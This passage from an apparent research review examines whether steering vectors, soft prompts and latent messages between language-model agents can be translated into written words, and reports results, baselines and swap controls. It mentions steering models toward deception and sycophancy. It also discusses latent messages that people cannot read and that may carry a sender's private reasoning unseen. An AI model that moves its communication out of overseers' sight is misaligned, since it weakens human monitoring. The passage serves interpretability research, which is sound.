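| misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Prompts nearly matched the vectors on traits and misaligned behavior and did much better on characters and public figures. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't easily supply facts, such as details of Curie's life. A name in a prompt lets the model use what it knows about the person.

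These averages hide large differences. Steering raised the score for hallucination, meaning made-up facts, over 60 points more than a short instruction did. The scores are also raw, so we can't calculate how much of a vector's function a prompt retains without the unsteered model's scores.

The steered answers were also much less relevant and coherent than the prompted ones. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, against about 80 with prompts, and their coherence was 49.3, against about 88. Both fell steadily as Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, while the target behavior peaked at moderate strengths and then faded. A prompt that made the model talk fluently like a pirate would be more useful than the vector, but it would not reproduce the vector's effects.

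Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer an explanation for the difference in quality. They took an answer that a model had written under an instruction, ran it through the model with and without that instruction, and subtracted the activations at each token:

Δᵢ = *h*ᵢ (with the instruction) − *h*ᵢ (without it)

Any prompt's effect at a given layer can be written this way, as a separate steering vector Δᵢ for each token. An ordinary steering vector would have the same effect as the prompt if every Δᵢ had the same direction and length, but the lengths varied a great deal. An instruction to be sycophantic, for example, changed Llama-3.2-3B's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. A constant vector changes the activations by the same amount at every token, including those where the instruction would have had almost no effect.

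Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a steering method to imitate a prompt. The method keeps one direction but calculates its strength at each token from that token's activation. It outperformed existing steering methods and compared favorably with prompting on two of three benchmarks. This result suggests that much of the gap between prompts and vectors comes from how people apply the vectors, and less of it from the vectors' directions.

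### Using the verbalization as the prompt

In all of these comparisons, people who knew which behavior they wanted wrote the prompts, rather than deriving them from the vector. The results indicate how well words can replace a vector when the translation is good, but they don't test a verbalizer. No published experiment seems to have used a steering vector's own verbalization as the prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing's concept vectors would be a good starting point. The experimenter would steer Qwen3-8B with each vector while it answers a set of questions, and record how often the concept appears in the answers. The verbalizer would then describe steered activations from many unrelated documents. Only details that recur across the descriptions would go into the prompt, since the rest probably describe the documents. The experimenter could turn these details into an instruction by adding a fixed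 sentence such as "Your answer should fit this description." Having another model write the instruction would be riskier, because that model might infer the concept from weak clues and add information the verbalizer had not provided.

The experiment would need two other prompts besides the runs with the vector and with no message. One would be the verbalization of a different vector, as a swap control. The other would be a plain instruction written by a person who knows the concept, to separate the verbalizer's mistakes from the limits of words and of the receiver.

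The questions in the final test should also be new. When Mishra and colleagues searched automatically for a prompt that would reproduce steered answers, the search typically produced prompts that quoted part of the answer and asked the model to repeat it. Such a prompt could score well on the question it came from but be useless on other questions.

The prompt may also be too strong. Suppose the concept appears in 10% of answers with no message, 60% with the vector and 95% with the prompt. Function retained would then be 85/50, or 170%. The experimenter could soften the instruction to "mention this occasionally" and choose the wording using a separate set of questions, as researchers already do when tuning a vector's strength. The comparison should also cover relevance and coherence. If the vector makes some answers less fluent, a prompt that matches the 60% but leaves every answer fluent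 has reproduced only part of the vector's effect.

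## Translating soft prompts into written instructions

Several groups have run round-trip tests on soft prompts by replacing the vectors with written instructions derived from them. The instructions kept most of the vectors' effect in some experiments and very little in others, often for reasons unrelated to how well the verbalizer translated the vectors.

### The nearest words

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest to it. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the resulting text can be about anything. They took five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a movie review is positive, and 62 unrelated texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. For each task and text, they trained a soft prompt *p* for GPT-2 Large to minimize

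task loss + *γ* ‖*p* − *t*‖² / *L*

where *t* is the row of embeddings for the unrelated text and *L* is its length in tokens. The first term teaches the task, and the second keeps each vector close to its assigned token. With *γ* at 0.01, the nearest words usually matched the unrelated text at least 94%, while accuracy fell by less than 2% compared with soft prompts trained on the task alone. On movie reviews it went from 92.4% to 91.9%. A soft prompt that classifies reviews correctly can therefore read as an instruction to do something else, or even the opposite.

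Khashabi and colleagues call this prompt waywardness. It is possible because each token's embedding is the nearest one for a whole region of the space, and training can search that region for a vector that makes the model do the task. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With only four tokens, keeping the vectors close to the text reduced accuracy.

These soft prompts were wayward by design, so ordinary ones may be easier to read. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) replaced ordinary soft prompts with their nearest tokens in a model that finds objects in images. The tokens achieved 24% of the soft prompts' gain over eight datasets, calculated from the paper's scores. On two of the datasets, they did worse than no soft prompt. The tokens were also close to the blank space from which training had started, so a reader could learn almost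 nothing from them.

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and Nayak (2025) trained soft prompts for GPT-2 to be readable. They found that the prompts became worse at their tasks as they became easier to interpret.

### Descriptions from the model's own activations

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, used the model itself to put its soft prompts into words. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the soft prompt through the model and copies the prompt's activations at one layer. It then runs a second prompt, which describes several other tasks, lists the possible answers for each, and ends with a row of placeholder tokens. It replaces the placeholders' activations with the copied ones, and the model continues the pattern by describing one more task. For a soft prompt that separated facts from opinions, Llama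 2 wrote "subjective opinion or objective fact?"

The best descriptions named every possible answer, and soft prompts that did better at their tasks generally produced better descriptions. Ramati and colleagues also found evidence that the descriptions reflect what the soft prompts do, by checking whether they predicted mistakes. They used a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where certain words happen to go with certain answers. When a description contained one of these words, the model tended to give the matching answer too often for sentences with that word, but it showed no such bias on average when the description contained none of them.

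Ramati and colleagues did not intend the descriptions to replace the soft prompts. They note that an accurate description may still not get the model to answer with the exact labels. InSPEcT also depends heavily on which layers the experimenter copies from and to. Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most of the 1,024 layer combinations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produce nonsense.

### A translator trained on pairs

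Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a separate verbalizer, which they call a translator. They used a public collection of language tasks, each with a written instruction and many example inputs with correct answers.

1. They trained a soft prompt for each of 635 tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 450 examples per task.
2. They trained another copy of the model to read the 20 vectors and write the task's instruction. This used 539 of the tasks, with ten paraphrases of each instruction to make up for the small number.
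3. For the other 96 tasks, the translator wrote ten verbalizations of each soft prompt. They tried all ten as prompts on the task's training examples and kept the best one.
4. They gave the model this text without the soft prompt and scored its answers on test examples.

The translator was trained on instructions that people had written for the tasks, since nobody knows the true description of a soft prompt. Its texts were fluent, and most were at least partly relevant. One task is to judge whether the second of two sentences joined by "because" could explain the first. The translation described judging whether an explanation for a plot hole was plausible. The task doesn't mention a plot hole, but the two labels, "plausible" and "not plausible", were exactly right. In a separate test on movie reviews with five grades from terrible to great, the translation was a completely unrelated instruction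 to sort texts into invitations, retweets and information.

### What the 32% means

The scores use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the model's output matches the right answer. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If the series has *m* words, the output *a* words and the right answer *b* words, the usual form of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2*m* / (*a* + *b*)

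An exact match scores 1. The soft prompts averaged about 0.70 and the translations 0.22, or about 32% of the soft prompts' score. InSPEcT's descriptions reached about 0.09, or 13%.

Correcting these ratios for the baseline requires the score of an uninformative prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues tested one that only told the model to give its best prediction of the output. They call InSPEcT the next closest method to their own, so the generic prompt presumably scored no more than about 0.09. The table gives function retained at both extremes, with the generic prompt scoring either 0.09 or 0.

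| Prompt | ROUGE-L | Function retained if generic = 0.09 | Function retained if generic = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| soft prompt | 0.70 | 100% | 100% |
| true instruction | 0.236 | 24% | 34% |
| translation, best of ten | 0.22 | 21% | 31% |
| translation, without selection | 0.18 | 15% | 26% |
| InSPEcT | 0.09 | 0% | 13% |

The corrected figure for the translations is therefore somewhere between 21% and 31%. Part of that comes from choosing the best of ten, which relies on examples with known answers and so adds a little information that did not come from the vectors. Someone who finds an unknown soft prompt and has no examples of its task should expect a figure closer to 0.18.

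Even if the translator reproduced the true instructions exactly, it would close only about 0.016 of the 0.48-point gap between its translations and the soft prompts. The true instructions' score of 0.236 comes from the training tasks, but Kongsomjit and colleagues report that the translations came close to the true instructions on the held-out tasks too. One randomly chosen paraphrase per instruction scored 0.269, so rewording the instructions changed the score more than replacing them with translations did. The 32% is therefore a poor measure of how well the translator interprets soft prompts.

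The results for individual tasks fit this. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as the generic prompt, and 25% did at least as well as the true instruction. For InSPEcT, 47% did at least as well as the generic prompt. These counts include ties, so 84% is not the share that beat the generic prompt.

Kongsomjit and colleagues also tested the translations on a second model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. All the fluent prompts scored higher with it than with Llama, though InSPEcT's descriptions fell behind the generic prompt. The translations therefore seem to work through their ordinary meaning, since a code specific to Llama would probably have failed. The test can't show how much of the soft prompts' effect the translations kept in gpt-4o-mini, because soft prompts for Llama don't work in that model.

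### Why the true instruction scores so low

Much of the gap may come from the format of the answers. In the task about explanations, suppose the right answer is "plausible" and the model writes "The explanation is plausible because the first event could cause the second." This is correct, but only one of its twelve words matches, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15. The wrong answer "not plausible" scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the two labels were equally common, a soft prompt that made the model write "not plausible" every time would average 0.83 without doing the task. Training on 450 examples fits a soft prompt to the length and wording of the answers. A written instruction often leaves some of this unspecified, and a chat model may add an explanation even when told not to.

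An experimenter could measure how much of a soft prompt's effect comes from format by training another soft prompt on the same inputs with the answers shuffled. It would learn the format but not how to do the task. Using its score as the baseline would exclude gains from format alone when calculating function retained. An easier check would be to add the same sentence about format to every written prompt.

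The soft prompt may also contain details about how to do the task. Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator was trained on descriptions of tasks, not of how to solve them. A soft prompt for judging reviews might make the model give extra weight to certain negative words. It might also use shortcuts like those Ramati and colleagues found, which raise the score on this dataset but nobody would put in an instruction. The true instruction then describes the task correctly but leaves out part of what the soft prompt does.

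The model's ability to follow instructions also matters. The fluent prompts did better with gpt-4o-mini, so Llama probably got less out of them than a stronger model could. The soft prompts had the advantage of being fitted to Llama, whereas the people who wrote the instructions were not writing for any particular model. A random paraphrase reached 0.269, so a search for the wording that works best with Llama would probably beat 0.236, though not necessarily by much.

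Kongsomjit and colleagues also found that a soft prompt can be easy to translate and still work badly. They trained a second translator on sorting tasks with five possible labels each, such as piano, violin, flute, guitar and drum. It recovered 80% of the labels on average, including for many soft prompts with accuracy below 50%. They suggest that these soft prompts may encode the right task but an 8-billion-parameter model can't always carry it out. Some of the tasks were also hard because their labels were near-synonyms.

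### Effects that words reproduce well

Written replacements do much better when the vector produces a behavior that can be described briefly. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained single vectors to act as new words for Google's Gemma-3-4B. Each vector replaced the adjective in the request "Give me a … answer", and training adjusted it until the model's answers had a certain property, such as being short or flattering. They then asked Gemma twelve questions about what the new word meant, had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn Gemma's replies into one prompt, and used that prompt in place of the new word.

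The first two columns below show how far each moved the model from its usual behavior (0%) toward that of the training examples (100%). The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Property of the answers | New word | Written description | Function retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 105% | 110% | 105% |
| flattering | 103% | 100% | 97% |
| refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 80% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 31% |
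| average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 90% |

An average of 90% is several times what the translator achieved, but these tasks are easier to put into words. Most of the scores are word counts or a model's ratings of an answer's general character, so the exact wording doesn't matter. The verbalizer also had help because the questions included the request for an answer of the new kind, so Gemma's replies often showed the property as well as describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini sometimes picked up the frequent use of "like" from the style of the replies. The description may therefore be based partly on the vector's effects on the replies. The first synonym that Gemma gave for each new word did much worse than a full description, closing only 25% of the gap on average.

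Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, made the round trip part of the translation. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it write 10,000 number sequences, which contain traces of the preference that people can't see. They then trained a soft prompt of 128 vectors to predict the sequences, put it in the system prompt's position, and asked the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model wrote its reply one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they used the text so far as a real system prompt, measured how well the model predicted the numbers, and kept the best four of 64 candidates.

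The final text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When the model received this text as its prompt, it named that animal as its favorite 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original instruction and 4% with no prompt. The text therefore retained 89% of the original instruction's effect, which shows that it recovered most of what went into the data. This figure is not quite the same as the share of the soft prompt's own effect that the text retained.

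One narrow task is not enough to test a translation, because texts with different effects can look nearly equivalent on it. Another search method found gibberish that closed 63% of the gap between no prompt and the original instruction in predicting the numbers, while the readable text closed 76%. But the gibberish raised the preference for the animal to only 9%.

Success was more likely here because a written instruction had produced the data, so words with the full effect existed. When Hu and colleagues created the preference with a steering vector instead, the translations named the animal much less often. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected another that predicted the numbers better. Hu and colleagues suggest that prompts are less expressive than changes inside the model, so putting the effect into words loses some of it. The two experiments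 here, in which words retained nine-tenths of the effect, are therefore compatible with the lower share in the work of Kongsomjit and colleagues. "Love cats" or "answer briefly" is far easier to put into words than everything a vector learns from 450 worked examples.

### How much the soft prompt adds to its translation

A verbalization can also work well because of information that didn't come from the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* controls for this. It trained soft prompts of one to three vectors for Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads both images and text, to find objects in 20 kinds of images, with ten labeled examples for each kind. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the model's boxes match the real objects.

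Asking the model directly what the vectors meant did not work, as it usually described the blank space they had started from. In a small experiment with soft prompts that made a model add or multiply a list of numbers, the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of unrelated scripts. When the question put two numbers after the vectors, as in training, it often named the operation correctly. But it usually failed to describe the soft prompt for adding one-digit numbers, even though it solved 96% of the problems with that prompt.

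For the image tasks, the researchers asked the model to describe the objects in each training image with the soft prompt in place. They condensed the descriptions into one written instruction and gave it to the model without the soft prompt. As a control, they repeated the procedure with no soft prompt at any stage.

| What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| names of the objects only | 10.8 |
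| instruction written without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| instruction written with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| soft prompt | 14.7 |

The instruction retains 1.7 of the 3.9 points (44%) that the soft prompt adds over the names alone. But the control recovers 1.4 of those points from the training images alone, so only 0.3 points, or 8% of the soft prompt's gain, depend on the model having the soft prompt when it wrote its descriptions. Even that difference may be due to chance, because the soft prompt improved the instruction on ten datasets, by 1.9 points on average, and made it worse on the other ten, by 1.4. The largest gain, 4.1 points, was on aerial images, where the model had little success to begin with. The 14.7 is also slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the test images to choose where in the input to put each soft prompt.

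Neither Kongsomjit and colleagues nor Hewitt and colleagues report a control quite like this one. It was less necessary for the translator, which was given only the vectors when it wrote its texts, but a translation of another task's soft prompt would still have been a useful swap control.

The written instructions from the image experiment did not carry over well to Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model. The original vectors, without any retraining, beat the text on 18 of the 20 datasets in that model. The text averaged 9.3, slightly below the 9.9 that the model scored with only the names of the objects.

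## Replacing latent messages between agents with words

When one agent sends another a vector, the experimenter can replace it with an ordinary written message. Researchers proposed translating such messages before today's language models existed, and the earliest work discussed here gives the clearest account of what makes a translation correct.

### Messages that lead to the same beliefs

Andreas and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play cooperative games. At each step, a player could send its partner a vector of 64 numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers, and the players learned to use them in whatever way raised their shared score. This left no examples of vectors paired with correct translations, so Andreas and colleagues compared how the networks used their vectors with how people used words in the same games.

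Their rule is that a vector and a phrase mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Let *a* be the speaker's situation, *b* what the listener can see, and *z* the message. A listener who knows how often speakers send *z* in each situation can work out a belief with Bayes' rule:

*p*(*a* | *z*, *b*) = *p*(*z* | *a*) *p*(*a* | *b*) / Σ *p*(*z* | *a*′) *p*(*a*′ | *b*)

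The sum runs over every situation *a*′ the speaker might be in. The mismatch between a vector *z* and a phrase *w* is the average KL divergence between the two beliefs:

*q*(*z*, *w*) = average of KL( *p*(*a* | *z*, *b*) ‖ *p*(*a* | *w*, *b*) )

The average gives most weight to situations in which both messages are likely. The translation of *z* is the phrase with the smallest *q*.

Suppose two drivers can't see each other, and the speaker's car is equally likely to be at a crossing or far from it. The agents send a certain vector mostly at the crossing, and people playing the same game have two common phrases:

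| Message | How often speakers send it at the crossing | How often far away | Listener's belief that the car is at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the vector | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| "I'm here" | 30% | 10% | 0.75 |
| "ok" | 60% | 60% | 0.50 |

The belief a listener forms from "I'm here" has a KL divergence of 0.007 nats from the belief formed from the vector, compared with 0.193 nats for "ok", so "I'm here" is the translation. Picking what people most often say in the situations where agents send the vector would give "ok", which tells the listener nothing. Andreas and colleagues used that method as a baseline and called it direct translation.

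They also proved a limit on how much reward a translation can cost. If *q* is at most *D*, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

reward with the translation ≥ reward with the original message − √(2*D*)

The proof first uses the KL divergence *D* to bound the total variation by √(*D*/2). A difference of that size in the listener's beliefs changes the expected reward of any action by at most the same amount. The listener may overrate the action it takes and underrate the one it should have taken, so it can lose up to twice as much, or √(2*D*). For "I'm here", the most it can lose is about 0.12.

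The guarantee covers games with one message and one action, and a listener that always chooses the best action given its beliefs. It is uninformative once *D* exceeds 0.5, because the loss it allows is then larger than the whole reward. The example from the first section, in which only an inaccurate word works, falls into this range. One language has a name for each of three shapes, and the other only has words for "few sides" and "many sides". The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives a *D* of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the listener has to guess between the levers. Translating it as "few" sends the listener to the right lever every time but gives it a false belief about the shape.

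Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. With a functional test alone, "few" would score higher as a translation.

### Translated messages in three games

In one game, the speaker had to tell the listener which of two colors was the target. Another game used two pictures of birds instead. In the third, two cars had to reach their goals without colliding, although neither could see the other. Andreas and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing the driving game nearly 400 times, with more than 2,000 messages. They built a dictionary matching the agents' vectors to phrases people had used, so the method could only select from those phrases.

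Belief matching beat both random and direct translation in the color and bird games. In the color game, a simulated human listener did slightly better with the agents' messages translated into words than with messages from people. The agents had apparently found a more effective way to tell colors apart, and the translations preserved some of that advantage.

The driving game was harder. In one test, a listener received a message and had to pick which of two situations the speaker had been in, so chance accuracy was 50%.

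| Speaker and message | Listener | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| agent, original vector | agent | 85% |
| person, original words | simulated person | 77% |
| agent, vector translated into words | simulated person | 57% |
| person, words translated into a vector | agent | 61% |

Direct translation scored 45% in both directions, which is worse than guessing. The simulated person matched real people's choices 77% of the time in this game, so the 57% figure only approximates what people would have understood.

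In the other test, Andreas and colleagues replayed a person's recorded moves and messages, translated the messages into vectors, and let a trained agent drive the second car. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, compared with 1.49 for direct translation, 1.35 for random translation and 1.93 for two agents using their own vectors. Belief matching therefore kept about a third of the advantage that two agents had over random translation. This figure is rough because the replayed person could not react to the agent, whereas a second agent could. Completion rates differed less, at 67% for belief matching, 64% for random translation and 71% for two agents.

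The driving test also replaced words with vectors, whereas a round trip starts with a vector and translates it into words. Andreas and colleagues did not give a trained agent the translation of another agent's vector. Their dictionary works both ways, so they could have translated each vector into a phrase and back, then measured how the agents drove.

Translation can also succeed without any human language. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, studied an agent that has to join a team whose members have already developed their own code of arbitrary symbols. It can study records of the team's messages and actions beforehand but can't practice with the team. The newcomer first develops its own code by training with copies of itself, then learns to translate between that code and the team's. This needed much less data on the team's messages than imitating a team member did,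 and it worked better when the records covered only part of the task. The newcomer can then cooperate with the team, but a person watching still can't read either code. A round trip through words has to produce intermediate text that makes sense to people as well as working for the receiver.

### How language models exchange hidden states

Agents built on language models can already write to each other, so a system that sends vectors has to offer some advantage over text. The main arguments for vectors are that text takes time to write and that a word carries far fewer bits than a vector.

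Interlat, Du and colleagues' household-task system from the first section, tests both arguments. The receiver has to learn to use the hidden states behind the sender's plan. Part of its training rewards it for responding differently to the right message and to one from another task, because without that reward it learned to ignore the message. Another part keeps its answers close to those it would give after reading the plan. Training also replaces the start of some messages, and sometimes the whole message, with the embeddings of the plan's words.

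Du and colleagues tested the receivers on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a limit of 20 steps. These are the success rates on the kinds of task seen in training:

| What the receiver gets | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden states | 70.5% | 61.2% | 70.7% |
| the plan in words | 64.3% | 54.5% | 62.9% |
| no message | 62.1% | 50.5% | 63.6% |
| hidden states from another task | 61.4% | 53.6% | 65.0% |
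| the plan in words, with a receiver trained on written plans | 67.1% | 57.9% | 69.4% |

The plan in words retains 26% of the hidden states' effect for the larger Qwen model, 38% for the smaller one and −10% for Llama. The receiver was trained mostly on vectors and seems to have handled written plans badly. Information missing from the words can't explain the Llama result, because hidden states from the wrong task gave a higher success rate than the right plan in words, which must contain more useful information. A receiver trained on written plans came within 1.4 points of the hidden states in Llama and 3.4 in the larger Qwen model.

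Training a receiver to expect messages also lowers its score when it gets none. With Qwen2.5-7B, such a receiver succeeded on 62.1% of tasks without a message, while a model that never received plans, in training or afterward, succeeded on 65.7%. Hidden states therefore added about 5 points over working alone, and the 8-point gap in the table partly reflects the harm of removing a message the receiver relied on.

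On MATH, a set of competition problems, the receiver scored 36.9% when given hidden states, 34.4% when given the plan in words and 33.3% with no message. A receiver trained on written plans did best overall, at 38.4%, but the one given hidden states did slightly better on the hardest problems (15.8% against 15.1%).

Sending all the hidden states saves the sender little time, since it has to write the plan to produce them, which took Qwen2.5-7B 9.19 seconds. Du and colleagues then trained a sender that feeds its hidden states back into itself to produce a few vectors without writing anything. Producing eight vectors took 0.20 seconds. With them, the success rate was 66.4% on familiar kinds of task but 60.5% on unfamiliar ones, slightly below the 62.2% reached on unfamiliar tasks with no message. An experimenter would have to test translations of these short messages on the familiar tasks,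 because the messages didn't help on the unfamiliar ones.

Other systems send the KV cache. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (June 2026) adjusted one model's cache so that another could use it, and tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. In the text condition, the senders forwarded their complete documents. In another condition, the receiver got all the documents directly.

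| Sender and receiver | Caches | Documents forwarded as text | Documents given directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion to 4 billion parameters | 56.0% | 23.8% | 35.9% |
| 4 billion to 8 billion | 57.8% | 47.5% | 53.5% |
| 14 billion to 4 billion | 39.1% | 23.8% | 35.9% |

These scores are the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The forwarded text contained every document in full, so the caches' advantage can't have come from facts missing from the text. The receiver also scored up to 12 points lower when the same documents arrived as forwarded messages than when it had them directly, so the message format alone lowered scores considerably. The caches may still have helped because the senders had already processed the documents.

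Over six benchmarks, a text exchange from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion-parameter model used an average of 2,965 tokens and 37.7 trillion arithmetic operations per question. Cache-to-Cache (C2C), a rival system that translates one model's cache into another's, used 340 tokens and 4.5 trillion operations. With C2C, the sender wrote nothing and the receiver wrote 106 tokens, compared with 497 in the text exchange. Liu warns against using such figures to rank systems from different papers, because the models, hardware, baselines and definitions of delay all differ.

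### Three comparisons

An experimenter can compare a latent message with text that the sender writes, with no message, or with a translation of the latent message into words. Only the comparison with a translation is a round-trip test. Papers on latent communication usually report the other two.

| What replaces the latent message | What a lower score would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
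| text written by the sender | this text does less for this receiver | whether a translation of the vectors would do better |
| a translation of the vectors | the translation lost something, or the receiver can't use it | which of the two happened |
| nothing | the receiver does better with some message | whether the content matters, and whether words could hold it |

A sender's text message can perform worse than its latent message simply because the text is short. In *Think Before You Speak* (2026), the text condition uses a one-sentence hint, while the latent condition draws on the sender's whole cache. If the latent condition performs better, a longer hint might have closed the gap.

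The receiver can also do its task as well with the sender's text as with the vectors, even if the text is not a translation of them. Suppose the sender writes "The key is in the cellar", but its vector also makes the receiver avoid the attic. Both messages lead to the key, but someone who read the text would not learn that the vector also steers the receiver away from the attic. *StateBridge* shows how extra content could get into the vectors. Its sender reasons privately, writes a message, and passes on the last 64 hidden states of the message without the words. The system does not send the hidden states of the private reasoning, but through attention, the states it does send may contain parts of that reasoning that the message never mentions.

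Interlat's written plan is closer to a translation than most such texts. The model sampled each word of the plan using the corresponding hidden state, so passing those states through its output layer recovers the plan, apart from the randomness in sampling. But this method uses each vector only to name the next word. A verbalizer might also find an alternative that the sender considered or a fact that it was going to use later.

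*Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that extracts shared "thoughts" from agents' hidden states and gives them back to the agents as vectors. For closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't obtain, it proposes computing the vectors from an embedding of each agent's written reply. Another useful comparison would be to run both versions on the same tasks. If they worked equally well, the hidden states would be adding nothing to what the replies already contain.

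No published experiment seems to have sent a language-model agent the decoded text of another agent's latent message. In LatentMAS, each agent passes its KV cache to the next. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) describes a LatentMAS debug mode that generates text alongside the latent messages for people to inspect. An experimenter could give the receiver this text instead of the cache and measure the difference.

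### A chess engine's state in words and vectors

The closest experiment so far replaces part of a chess engine's output. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, to language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks included imitating players of different strengths, judging how interesting puzzles are, and writing commentary.

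The language model could query the engine about any position. One version received a text listing the engine's preferred moves, with a probability and a value for each. The other received the same text plus 32 vectors, which a small trained network computed from the engine's internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers. Both versions had the same training, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning.

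The version with vectors earned more reward than the text-only version on every task. The gap grew during training and did not disappear with larger models. On commentary and puzzle interest, the text-only version's reward stayed flat. The text-only version also tended to follow the engine's top move whatever the task, while the version with vectors learned to query hypothetical positions several moves ahead.

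S I and colleagues call this gap "verbalization debt" and argue that the engine's knowledge can't be translated faithfully into text. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the text is a fixed summary of the engine's recommendations and nobody tried to put the 1,024 numbers into words. A description such as "White's king is exposed, and the knight has no safe square" might have helped the commentary a great deal. The training also favored the vectors, because the network producing them adapted to each task while the text format never changed. To run a round-trip test, researchers would train a verbalizer on the engine's state, add the verbalizer's description to the list of moves in place of the vectors, and measure how much of the gap closed.

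In *HyLaT* (2026), agents send each other both latent vectors and text. When an agent writes the important part of its answer, it attends partly to the other agent's text and partly to its own latent vectors. An experimenter replacing the latent vectors with words would have to leave the existing text unchanged.

### Sending the wrong message

A latent message may contain nothing to translate even if it improves the receiver's answers, because the vector may only set off more computation or put the model in a generally better state. A swap control is therefore worth running before translation. It tests whether the receiver uses the message's content by substituting a message produced in the same way from a different example.

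In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used this control on diffusion language models, which start from a text whose words are all hidden and fill it in over many rounds of revision. While two of these models worked on their own answers, a small adapter turned one's internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers and passed them to the other. Training changed only the adapter.

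The main test used QASC, a set of science questions that each have eight possible answers and depend on two facts. Gazzaev and colleagues gave each agent one of the facts, mixed with four irrelevant ones, and scored only the first agent's answers to 1,000 questions.

| What the receiver gets | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| no message | 72.6% |
| messages about the same question, in four exchanges | 80.8% |
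| messages about another question, in four exchanges | 46.8% |
| one message about the same question, just before answering | 87.8% |

The wrong messages reduced accuracy by 34 points compared with the right ones, so their content matters. In a simpler task, Gazzaev and colleagues changed a single fact that the sender knew. The receiver switched to the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9% of cases, the same as its accuracy with unaltered messages.

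Only 8.2 of the 34 points are what the right messages added to the receiver's score when working alone. The other 25.8 are what it lost when the wrong messages misled it. The choice of baseline therefore affects the calculation of function retained. A translation that scored 76.7% would keep half of the 8.2-point gain. With the swapped message as the baseline, it would seem to keep 88%, and sending no message would seem to keep 76%.

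### When another example's message works just as well

In LatentMAS, giving the receiver a cache from another question often makes no difference to accuracy. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran this swap control on standard benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B answered 93.7% of questions correctly with either the right cache or a swapped one. On MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions, it scored 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with a swapped one. Their statistical tests ruled out a difference in either direction of more than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers report.

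Replacing the MedQA cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points. An experimenter who used zeros as the no-message condition would conclude that the cache was important. A message about a different patient would then seem to retain 97% of the cache's function, so almost any translation could pass such a test.

The results reversed when the receiver needed something only the sender knew. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four invented facts, each linking one random seven-letter string to another, and asked the receiver which of four strings went with a given one. They ran 1,500 trials per condition with Qwen3-8B:

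| What the receiver gets | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| the right cache | 100% |
| a cache about four irrelevant facts | 24% |
| a cache from another example | 11% |
| zeros | 2% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the irrelevant facts neither helped nor hurt the receiver. Accuracy was lower with the cache from another example because the receiver relied on that example's facts, choosing the answer that fit them nearly two thirds of the time. The zeros probably disrupted the model's output altogether. A message about irrelevant facts is the best of these baselines for a round-trip test, because it keeps any general benefit of receiving a well-formed message without misleading the receiver.

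The same test gave very different results for other systems. C2C answered 23% of questions correctly whether it used the right cache or one from another example, so its low cost in the earlier comparison doesn't show that it carries the sender's private facts. KVComm, which sends the caches of 11 of the model's 36 layers, scored 32% with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one. In all three systems, the receiver answered almost every question correctly when the facts were written in its prompt. The receiver could therefore use the facts in words, but the experimenters had supplied those words. A verbalizer would have to recover the strings from the cache, and NLAs tend to get such exact details wrong.

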